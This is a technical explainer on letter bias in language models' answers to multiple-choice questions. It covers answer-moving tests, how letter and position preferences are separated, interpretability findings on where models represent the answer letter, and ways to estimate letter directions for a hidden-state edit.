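# Removing Answer-Letter Bias from Language Models by Editing Hidden States on Multiple-Choice Questions

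## How a model picks an answer letter, and what letter bias is

Letter bias is a language model's tendency to favour certain option letters on multiple-choice questions, regardless of what the options say. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice exam questions because a program can mark a letter without judging prose. The scores rest on the assumption that a model chooses by the content of the options, meaning their text. But reordering the options often changes which one the model chooses, so part of the score depends on which letter the correct answer was given.

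One can reduce letter bias from outside the model by averaging its answers over several orderings of the options or by correcting its output probabilities. Another approach edits the model's internal state as it answers, to remove the part that encodes which letter is which. The easiest way to see what this edit changes is to follow one question through a model.

### From prompt to letter

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave Phi-3-mini, a small open model, a school science question in several orders. One of them was this:

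```
Question: Which type of energy does a radiator give off?
A. electrical
B. heat
C. light
D. solar
Answer:
```

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks), and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

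Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last token, here the colon after "Answer", can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the letter from this token's position, called the answer position. The order of the options affects the model's computation there even when their wording stays the same. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* that the model encodes the position of every token, and that these encodings influence how strongly tokens attend to one another. Moving an option therefore changes its position encoding and the information that reaches the answer position.

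After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the answer position, $h$, by an output matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one raw score, or logit. For the letter A, whose row is $w_A$:

$$z_A = w_A \cdot h$$

An evaluator who only wants a letter keeps four of these scores, the letter logits, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

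$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer. This procedure is called the first-token readout because it uses only the first token the model would write. On the prompt above, Phi-3-mini gave A a probability of 0.56 and B a probability of 0.44, so it answered that a radiator gives off electrical energy. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and these probabilities mean that A's logit was higher than B's by $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or only about 0.24.

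A model's measured accuracy also depends on which token is scored for each letter. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, "D" and " D" with a leading space are different tokens with different rows in the output matrix. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Scoring the letter together with its space raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (the 8-billion-parameter version) from 61.5% to 63.9% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Anyone testing an edit has to fix this convention beforehand, or a two-point gain from a change in scoring could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

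Instead of using a first-token readout, evaluators can let the model write out its reasoning and then extract the letter from the finished text. Llama 3.1 8B reached 70.1% on MMLU this way in the same comparison. With this method, the letter depends on everything the model has written since the prompt, so an edit made only at the answer position affects the letter only indirectly. Research on editing out letter bias therefore mostly concerns the first-token readout, where one hidden state determines the answer.

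### The answer-moving test

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias by moving the correct option in every MMLU question to A, running the models, and then doing the same for B, C and D. A model that chose purely by content would score the same each time. The models in the table are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

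| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Original order | All correct at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B gained 15 points when every correct answer was placed under A, enough to overtake GPT-3.5-turbo, which it trailed by 14 points in the original order. Falcon-40B-instruct gained most when the correct answers were all under D. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B also favored A, choosing it 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

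Zheng and colleagues measured letter bias as the standard deviation of recall across letters. A letter's recall is the share of questions with that letter as the correct answer that the model gets right. A simpler measure, how often the model picks each letter, is also skewed when a benchmark's correct answers are unevenly distributed across letters.

Letter bias followed no common pattern across 20 models. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters, so letter frequencies in the training text cannot be the whole explanation. Within one model, the bias was moderately similar across subjects. Worked examples in the prompt could reverse it. For example, LLaMA-30B avoided C with no examples but favoured it with five. An estimate of letter bias therefore applies only to the model and prompt format it was measured on, and so does any edit based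 on it.

The test can also separate letter preference from knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applied it to Ukrainian legal exam questions, with the question hidden and only the options shown. If a model ignores content and picks letter $j$ with probability $q_j$, its accuracy when every correct answer is at $j$ is exactly $q_j$, so its four accuracies sum to 1 however strong its preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong preference, scoring 0.122 with the correct answers at A and 0.650 with them at D. But its four accuracies summed to 1.427, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 showed almost no letter preference and a sum of 2.009. A model can therefore have a strong letter bias and still use the content, which is why it is worth trying to remove only the bias.

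### The letter or the place

In an ordinary list, B is always the second option. A model that picks B too often may favour the token "B", giving it extra probability before the content of the options has any effect, or it may favour the second position. The answer-moving test changes the letter and position together, so it cannot separate these two explanations. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so results from one ordering could not show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

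Separating a preference for letters from a preference for positions requires breaking the link between the two. To test GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the model favoured positions, shuffling should have largely evened out its recall across letters, but the standard deviation of recalls on MMLU only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. They then removed the labels and had the model write out the option it chose, and the standard deviation dropped to 1.0. Both results suggest that the letter token was the main source of the bias in that model.

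Other evidence is less clear. For open models, removing the labels also meant scoring each option by the likelihood of its full text instead of comparing letter logits, so a change in bias could come partly from the new scoring method. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without labels. In Llama-2-70B the bias grew slightly on MMLU, which suggests that a preference for letters and a preference for positions had been cancelling each other. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and found that removing the labels pushed the correct answers further towards the first position.

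Changing the symbols does not cleanly separate position bias from token bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time under the three schemes, and the paper concludes, against Zheng and colleagues, that position matters more than the token. But Zheng and colleagues had also tried lower-case letters and digits and seen no marked reduction in bias, and they still attributed most of it to tokens. A stable preference fits either explanation, because "A" and "1" each start a familiar series and a model could have learned similar habits for both. Sonnet 4.6's choice of the last option did change with the symbols, from 41.5% under Latin letters to 47.7% under Cyrillic and 31.0% under digits, so tokens play some part in its bias too. The mixture probably differs between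 models, so the GPT-3.5-turbo result can't be assumed to hold for another model without repeating the label experiments.

### How the bias varies in newer models

Newer models than those Zheng and colleagues tested still show letter bias. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer had the most favourable letter than when it had the least favourable one.

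The favoured letter varies between models. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and LLaMA models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. In some models, the bias is mainly against a letter. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers of 899 teacher-exam questions to each letter in turn and found several models that tended to avoid D, with no matching preference for A. Avoiding a letter lowers accuracy just as favouring one does, and a correction designed only for favoured letters will miss it.

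Hiding the question removes most of the information a model could use to answer, which makes its letter bias easier to see. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that without the question, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of items, Ministral 8B chose A on 2%, and Pixtral Large chose B on 46%. Llama 3.1 8B barely used the options but still scored above chance, at 29.2%, because A was the correct answer on 29% of the items.

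The strongest models seem to have less letter bias under ordinary conditions. Ok and colleagues tested three closed GPT models on 535 MMLU questions and detected no uneven preference among letters in any of them. Their test was conservative, although it did detect uneven preferences in nearly two fifths of the pairings of an open model with a benchmark. Closed models can answer a repeated prompt differently, so they also asked every question twice with the options in the same order, to separate this randomness from sensitivity to order. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8% of the questions when the prompt was repeated and on 21.0% when the options were reordered. For the other two models, reordering made no more difference than repetition.

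Written reasoning does not reliably remove the bias. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's bias on MMLU only slightly, from 5.5 to 4.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small open models making economic choices and found that reasoning increased it in three and reversed its direction in the fourth. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), rearranging the options in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, changed most of the reasoning models' scores by more than 5 points.

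### Balanced orderings

A single ordering cannot show whether a model chose A for its content or for its letter. Balanced orderings can: they are a set of option orders in which every option appears equally often under every letter. The cheapest such set for four options consists of four rotations, each of which shifts every option down one place and brings the last one to the top. The radiator question then takes these forms, with Phi-3-mini's answers as Ok and colleagues recorded them:

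| A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat | not given | not given |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model picked A in all four rows, so the content of its answer changed each time. If it had chosen "heat" every time, it would have picked each letter once. An evaluator who used only the first row would have recorded a correct answer. Comparing the rows requires no answer key and gives two measures. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen content changes. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

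Rotating the options covers only 4 of the 24 possible orders, so a model may keep its answer under all four and change it under a fifth. Each letter also stays in the same position, so rotations can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its position. This matters less when correcting answers under ordinary labels, because both preferences shift the same four logits. Prior correction therefore treats them as one quantity and divides the letter probabilities by an estimate of their combined effect.

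The radiator question also shows why the lean is hard to take out. To make "heat" win in the last row, one would have to lower A's logit by a little over 0.75. The same reduction would apply in the first row, where "heat" stands under A, and the correct answer would survive there only if its lead exceeded that amount. An edit to the hidden state faces the same conflict in a sharper form. The gap between two letters is

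$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h$$

and the model's answer has to pass through this gap as well, since it can express a choice of content only as a letter. Deleting everything in the final hidden state that separates A from B would leave the two letters tied on every question. A useful edit has to remove the part of the gap that is there whatever the options are, and keep the part that depends on where "heat" stands.

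## Where the answer letter is represented inside the model

An edit at the answer position changes the hidden state after one layer, and the remaining layers then run on the edited state. After the last layer, the answer and the bias both affect the same letter logits. But at an earlier layer, the state might encode the choice in another form, such as the option's place in the list, in which case the choice might survive the removal of letter information.

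Researchers investigate where a model represents the answer letter using probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the correct letter, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the fact can be decoded from the state, but the model may not use it. Activation patching copies a hidden state, or part of one, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer changes, the copied part has a causal effect on the answer.

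### Heads that attend to the correct letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, on six MMLU subjects that it answered well. Smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when judged by letter, about chance, but 32% when judged by the text of the options. On an artificial test that asked only which option matched a given string, it spread its probability evenly over the four letters. It had learned that a letter should come next, but not how to connect an option to its letter, a skill known as symbol binding.

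To find the parts of the large model that raise the correct letter's logit, Lieberum and colleagues used the fact that each layer adds its output to a running sum. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads (separate attention mechanisms that run side by side) and one small network. If $f_i$ is what component $i$ adds at the answer position, the logit of A is a sum with one term per component:

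$$z_A = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i w_A \cdot f_i$$

Here $r$ is a scaling factor that the model applies before the output matrix. A component's direct effect on a letter is its term for that letter minus the average of its terms for all four letters. Of about 5,200 components, 32 heads and 13 small networks accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect on the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues then replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer, and the model gave that prompt's answer with most of its usual accuracy.

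Some of the 32 heads, called correct-letter heads, attend from the answer position to the letter of the correct option and copy it into the hidden state, which raises that letter's logit. A head's attention to each earlier token depends on how well a query, computed from the hidden state at the answer position, matches a key computed from that token. Lieberum and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages and kept only the three directions with the most variation, which held roughly 65–80% of the variance. Patching in attention computed from these directions alone had the same effect as using the full queries and keys.

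In this three-dimensional space, the keys of the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points span at most three dimensions, so three is expected for a head that only has to distinguish four labels. The head worked using only these dimensions, which is the more informative result. The query comes from the hidden state at the answer position, so an edit that removed the few directions the head reads there would stop it from finding the correct letter.

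The three directions seem to encode both an option's place in the list and something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual labels, the low-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With digits as labels, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. More recently, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* found low-dimensional query and key subspaces in language models, including some for binding.

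The correct-letter heads get their queries partly from earlier heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. The clearest example, in layer 24, attends from the answer position to the end of the correct option's text. Patching its output changed which letter the correct-letter heads attended to. This is causal evidence that, in Chinchilla, information about the correct content reaches the answer position and then helps select the letter.

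Other components among the 45 seem less sensitive to which option is correct. Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct, and most of the 13 small networks strongly favour one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues did not measure letter bias, but components like these could plausibly produce it. When B was the correct answer, patching almost any one of the 45 components lowered B's logit, and the paper does not explain why.

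### The layer at which the letter is settled

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the depth at which the answer position starts to determine the letter. They tested the open models Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The questions came from MMLU, from HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage) and from a colour task whose prompt contains the answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The colour task requires almost no knowledge, so errors on it mostly reflect failures of symbol binding.

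In the patching experiment, the researchers gave a model the same question twice, with the correct option under A and then under B, and kept only the questions it answered correctly both times. They then reran the A prompt, replacing the hidden state at the answer position after one layer with the corresponding state from the B prompt. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer stayed at A when they replaced the state before layer 24, and switched to B when they replaced it at layer 24 or any later layer. The switch also happened at layer 24 on HellaSwag, with small effects at layers 22 and 23. When they patched parts of layers separately, most of the effect came from attention.

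The early replacements probably failed because later attention layers could still retrieve the A prompt's answer from its options. The later ones succeeded because the information needed for the answer had already reached the answer position. Across the three models, one to three middle layers made this difference, and which ones depended on the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

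Wiegreffe and colleagues also used vocabulary projection, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate hidden state as if the model ended there. In Olmo, the chosen letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29, shortly after layer 24. The hidden state therefore determines the answer a few layers before the answer shows clearly in the letter logits. An edit based on the rows of the output matrix could miss the letter information at layer 24.

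When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only at a late layer. One explanation is that these models first represent the answer as a position in the list, which they map to A, B, C or D by default, and then look up the actual label. The patching experiment can't confirm this, because moving the correct option from A to B changed both its letter and its position.

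### Separating the position from the letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, with prompts that separate the correct option's position from its letter. They proposed that a model first computes a pointer to the position and then uses it to fetch the letter. To test this with the radiator question, suppose one prompt lists A. electrical, B. heat, C. light, D. solar, and another lists Q. light, Z. solar, R. electrical, X. heat. Copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer D, the fourth label in the first prompt, while copying only the letter should make it answer X.

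Copying an entire hidden state moves both at once, so Mueller and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, a method that learns perpendicular directions in the hidden state. It swaps only the component along those directions between two prompts, and adjusts the directions to make the model's answers match the predicted ones as often as possible. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over all layers.

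| Model and task | Position, whole state (%) | Position, learned directions (%) | Letter, whole state (%) | Letter, learned directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, colours | 44 | 77 | 61 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, colours | 46 | 77 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | 49 | 78 | 35 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | 43 | 76 | 63 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 47 | 74 | 68 | 88 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the learned directions for position scored between 84% and 100% at the best layer. This is causal evidence that models represent the position of the correct option in a form that can be changed separately from its letter. In Gemma, the position could be isolated in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the answer position.

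At each layer, Mueller and colleagues took the better result from two tokens, the correct option's letter and the answer position, so these average scores do not describe the answer position alone. They used 16 learned directions for position, but for the letter they used half as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. They chose that number in advance, so it doesn't show that letter identity needs that many directions, and a high score doesn't show that three would be enough. Directions trained to fit a hypothesis can also overfit, which is why Lieberum and colleagues preferred to extract theirs without such training.

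Linear directions may not capture all the letter information, so a linear edit could leave some behind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions in a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. The competition also covered other tasks, so its results are only a general reason to suspect this.

### Choosing an option, then binding it to a letter

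If a model represents an option's place in the list before it represents the letter, it may choose an option before it reaches the answer position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 2,365 ARC-Easy questions and a version of the colour task. Their prompts ended in "Answer: (", so the opening bracket was the answer position.

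The first step was to train a probe on the hidden state at the line break after each option, to predict whether that option was correct. The probe's predictions improved with depth and stayed strong in the late layers. Without retraining, the probe trained on ARC-Easy also identified the correct colour perfectly in the middle and late layers of both models. Each option's correctness can therefore be decoded before the model reaches the end of the prompt.

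Wong and colleagues used a second probe to predict which of the four options was correct from the tokens after the option list. It succeeded at the line break after the last option in the middle layers, and near the bracket in late layers. With ordinary labels, each position always has the same letter, so the probe could have been reading either one. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters, left the option texts in order, and tested the same probe again. At the line break in the middle layers, it still predicted the correct option's position but no longer its letter. Near the bracket in late layers, it predicted the new letter almost perfectly but failed to predict the position.

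Wong and colleagues therefore propose that the model selects an option soon after reading the list, and links that option to a letter only when it is about to answer. The shuffling test is good evidence of what can be decoded at each position, but the causal evidence that the model has already selected an answer at the line break is weaker. To test this, they copied the part of the hidden state that the four-way probe uses from one prompt into another. Copying it at the line break or at "Answer" had almost no effect on the letter logits. Copying it at the colon had some effect, and copying it at the bracket had a much larger one.

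A probe can detect the early winner, but nobody has shown that the model uses it. The model might compute the winner and never use it, use it in directions that the probe does not read, or go back to the separate options when it answers.

Another patching experiment supports the last possibility. Wong and colleagues made an altered copy of a prompt by swapping either the letter or the text of the correct option with that of another option. At the line breaks, they then copied either the whole hidden state or only the correctness score (the component along the first probe's direction) from the original prompt into the altered one. They matched options either by content or by letter. In the table, 0 means the patch had no effect on the original answer letter's logit, and 1 means it fully restored that logit.

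| What was copied, and how options were matched | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness score, same content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness score, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, same content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

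Wong and colleagues interpret the first two rows as a sign that the correctness score is tied to the letter, but a score with no letter information would produce the same pattern. Matching options by content gives a correct option the score of a correct option, so nothing should change. Matching them by letter gives a wrong option a high score, which should move the model towards that option's letter. On this reading, the experiment shows that the scores at the separate options affect the answer, strongly in Llama and more weakly in Qwen.

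The third row suggests that the hidden state at each option's line break also contains that option's letter. When only the letters were swapped, each option kept its text and its place in the list, yet copying the whole state brought back the original letter. A model may therefore store each option together with its letter but keep its overall choice separate from the letter of that choice.

### Whether options carry a mark of correctness

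An option-level score that affects the answer is close to what researchers call a correct-answer feature, a direction in the hidden state at an option's tokens that marks the option as right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The feature was active on 1945 and interacted with the queries of a small group of attention heads at the answer position, which led them to attend to that option. The researchers then weakened the feature on 1945 and added it to one of the wrong options to test whether this would redirect the answer. They regard the mechanism as confirmed, but they demonstrated it on a single question.

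There is a logical limit to how much a feature like this can explain. Attention only reaches backwards, so an option's tokens can only carry a mark of correctness if the prompt up to that point is enough to judge the option. It isn't enough if the question comes after the options, or if the right answer depends on later options. For example, if the question is which of several hands wins at rock-paper-scissors and "rock" is listed first, its tokens cannot show whether it is correct, because the next option could be scissors or paper. If a model can answer such questions, it must do so some other way.

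This objection is compatible with Wong and colleagues' results. All their prompts put the question first, and most school science questions allow a reader to judge each option separately, so a model could well compute a score for each option as it reads. But the objection shows that these scores cannot be the only mechanism, and that the probe results may not carry over to other prompt formats. It is weaker against the two-stage account as a whole. After the last option, the model has read every alternative, so it could compare them there even if it couldn't judge them one by one. If the question came last, the model would have to choose after reading it, but it could still choose an option before binding it to a letter.

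Lieberum and colleagues speculate about a mechanism that would work whether the question comes before or after the options. The content gatherers might form a query from the question and attend to whichever option text matches it best, without any earlier mark of correctness. One could test this by patching the same heads in prompts that place the question before the options and in prompts that place it after them. If the same heads produced the answer in both formats, correctness scores would look more like an aid than the main mechanism. Comparing attention patterns alone would not be enough, because a head could attend to the same option for different reasons in the two formats.

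### What this means for an edit at the answer position

In the last layers, the letter directions carry both the bias and the chosen answer. When the researchers inserted a hidden state at layer 24 or later, Olmo's answer followed the inserted state, so the state at those layers contains the choice. An edit there can reduce the bias, but it must preserve most of the variation along the letter directions.

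Removing a few directions well before that point is unlikely to damage the model's choice, since even replacing Olmo's whole hidden state at the answer position before layer 24 did not change its answer. But later attention layers then bring in letter information, and could bring bias with it. Single-letter heads like Chinchilla's would add bias this way if they acted after the edit.

Between these depths, there may be layers where the hidden state at the answer position encodes the chosen option's place in the list but not yet its letter. Mueller and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest this. Removing letter directions in these layers might preserve the choice, but there may be little bias to remove, because a preference for the token "B" may not have entered the state yet. A preference for the second place in the list could already be present, but removing information about place would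 also remove the choice.

These findings don't determine which layer to edit in a particular model. The content gatherer in Chinchilla is 30% of the way through the network and its strongest correct-letter head is halfway through, while the decisive layer in Olmo is three quarters of the way through. The experiments also traced how models arrive at correct answers, but did not measure where letter bias enters. Wiegreffe and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues excluded questions that the models got wrong. Letter bias harms accuracy most on questions where no option has a clear lead, and the fixed preferences of single-letter heads and similar components may matter much more on those questions than they did in these experiments.

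## Finding the directions that carry letter identity

After picking a layer to edit, experimenters need to find the directions in the hidden state that separate the letters. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 dimensions in its hidden state, and the letter subspace should take up very few of them. If each letter shifts the state by a fixed vector, the four shifts differ along at most three dimensions, like the corners of the tetrahedron in Chinchilla. With $k$ options, the limit is $k-1$. The estimation methods differ in what they assume about these shifts and in what they capture besides letter identity.

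### Rows of the output matrix

The cheapest method needs no questions at all. Since only differences between letter logits affect the answer, one takes the letters' four rows of the output matrix, $w_A$ to $w_D$, and subtracts their mean from each:

$$d_j = w_j - \tfrac{1}{4}(w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D)$$

The four vectors $d_j$ sum to zero, so at most three are independent. A standard routine such as QR decomposition turns them into three perpendicular unit vectors. The difference between any two letter logits depends only on the part of the final state that lies in the space these three vectors span.

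The rows have to belong to the exact tokens that the evaluator scores, because "D" and " D" are different tokens and give different directions. The model also normalises the final state before applying the output matrix, and Wiegreffe and colleagues include this step in their formula for the logits. Normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so edits made before that step should use rows multiplied by the same gains.

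This method is exact only after the last layer, and even there the rows capture little of what distinguishes one answer from another. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on spelling questions, such as what the last letter of a word is, and trained a probe on the final state projected onto the span of the answer tokens' rows. With three worked examples in the prompt, this probe was 0.12 more accurate than one trained on a random subspace of equal rank. But it was only 0.017 more accurate than one trained on the same number of leading principal components (the directions in which the states vary most), and without examples it was no more accurate than that probe. The span held a median of 7% of the variation between the average states for different answers. The other 93% can't affect the letter after the last layer, but at an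 earlier layer it might, because later layers could still turn it into a difference between logits.

### Differences between mean hidden states

The next method estimates the shifts from data. It runs multiple-choice questions through the model, saves the hidden state at the answer position, sorts the states into four groups by letter and averages each group. It then follows the same steps as the first method, using the four group means instead of the four rows. It requires one run of the model per prompt.

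Tang and colleagues used the two-letter version, $m_B - m_A$, on models that write questions. They grouped states by the letter the model later assigned to the correct answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding the vector at the question's next-to-last token changed the correct answer's letter from A to B in over 22% of cases at the best layer. The effect was weaker and less stable at the last token, usually a question mark. A direction estimated at one token may therefore work poorly at an adjacent one.

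For models that answer questions, one can group the states by the letter the model chose or by the letter of the correct option. A simplified description of the state shows why the choice matters:

$$h = c + s_k + b$$

Here $k$ is the letter of the option whose content the model prefers, $s_k$ is the shift for that letter, $c$ depends on the question, and $b$ is a constant that includes the letter bias.

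Suppose the data contain every question with its correct option under each letter in turn. When the states are grouped by correct letter, $c$ and $b$ have the same average in all four groups, so they cancel in the differences between groups and only the shifts remain. Grouping therefore finds the directions of the shifts. The bias appears instead in the position of the overall mean along those directions.

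This grouping works poorly when the model often gets the answers wrong. If the model selects the correct content with probability $p$ and otherwise selects each wrong option equally often, the difference between two group means is multiplied by $(4p-1)/3$. At 40% accuracy only a fifth of the full difference remains, and at 25% none does. On hard questions, the estimate can therefore be mostly noise.

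Grouping by chosen letter avoids this because it also uses the model's errors, and it needs no answer key. It captures the letter the model is about to give, whether content or letter bias led to it. But the four groups now contain different questions. Phi-3-mini chose A for the radiator question in all four rotations, so this question would add four states to A's group and none to the others. Questions on which the model has no clear preference end up in the group for its favoured letter, so the difference between A and B partly reflects how confident the model is. One remedy is to subtract each question's average state over its orderings before grouping. The radiator question's four states then sum to zero and no longer shift A's mean towards that question's content.

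*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with written reasoning. Its two groups of states came from different points in the reasoning, and one group came more often from hard steps, so the difference between their means partly reflected subject and difficulty. The proposed fix is to estimate question-specific directions from the question text alone and project them out, but this weakens the wanted direction if it overlaps with them. Balanced orderings are safer because they prevent the mismatch between the groups.

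### How an unbalanced answer key leaks in

In a benchmark's original order, the questions whose correct answer is A are different from those whose correct answer is D. If the question writers tend to put "all of the above" last, the D group will contain more questions with that answer, and the estimated direction for D will partly encode "all of the above". Collecting more questions in the same order doesn't help, because a systematic difference doesn't average out.

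The second leak is into the average state, which mean subtraction uses as its measure of the bias. Let $f_k$ be the share of questions with the correct answer under letter $k$, and suppose that the model knows all the answers. The average state is then

$$\bar h = \bar c + b + \sum_k f_k\, s_k$$

We can take the four shifts to sum to zero because $b$ can absorb anything they have in common. With balanced orderings, every $f_k$ is 1/4 and the last term vanishes. If A is correct on 29% of questions, as on the Ukrainian legal exam, and the other letters share the rest equally, the term is about $0.053\,s_A$. If a correct answer under A gives A a lead of 5 logits, the term is about 0.27 logits, slightly more than the 0.24 by which "electrical" beat "heat" in the example. Subtracting this average would penalise the model for correctly answering A.

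*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) analyses which questions many models tend to get wrong together. With only one ordering of the answer options, one of the main patterns could have come from either the questions' content or the letters of their correct answers. When the options were rotated, the pattern mostly followed the letters. Each question's position in the pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the position predicted from its new letter, but at only −0.06 to 0.16 with its original position. For a similar reason, *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of questions about videos, left the original ordering out of its test for letter preferences.

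Directions estimated from rotations still mix an option's letter with its place in the list. To separate the two, one can shuffle the labels independently of the option texts, then group the same hidden states once by letter and once by place. This gives up to three directions for letter and three for place.

### Principal components of forced-letter states

A third method makes the model give a particular letter regardless of content. It runs each question with four prompts, each requiring a different letter, records the hidden states, and subtracts their average for that question. The leading principal components of these differences serve as the letter directions. SteerFair, the method in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (2024), takes this approach.

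The method needs no answer key, and every question contributes equally to every letter. But the model may represent an instruction to answer B differently from a mild preference for B. If one forces the letter by writing it into the prompt and reads the state at that token, the state also encodes B as a token the model has just read, rather than one it is about to write. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance alone, so the first three may not be about letters.

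Comparing prompts in pairs gives more control over what varies. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and changed only how they had to reply, for example "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, or the reverse. For each input, they took the difference between the hidden states under two instructions, subtracted the average difference and found the directions along which the results varied most. They kept as many directions as were consistent across both halves of the data, a median of eight. This is more than the limit for letters because their instructions also included yes/no and true/false replies, full sentences and negated questions.

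Subtracting the average difference is safe in their design, where "A" is the right reply for some inputs and the wrong one for others. If every pair compared the correct option at A with the correct option at B, the average difference would be $s_A - s_B$, and subtracting it would remove the letter direction itself.

### Linear probes and concept erasure

The weight vectors of a linear probe trained to predict the letter from the hidden state, one per letter, can also serve as directions. Projecting them out once rarely removes all information about the letter, because a second probe can often predict it from other directions. Iterative null-space projection trains a probe, projects out its weight vectors, trains another on what is left and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) applied this method to 18 part-of-speech classes in BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions,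 and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

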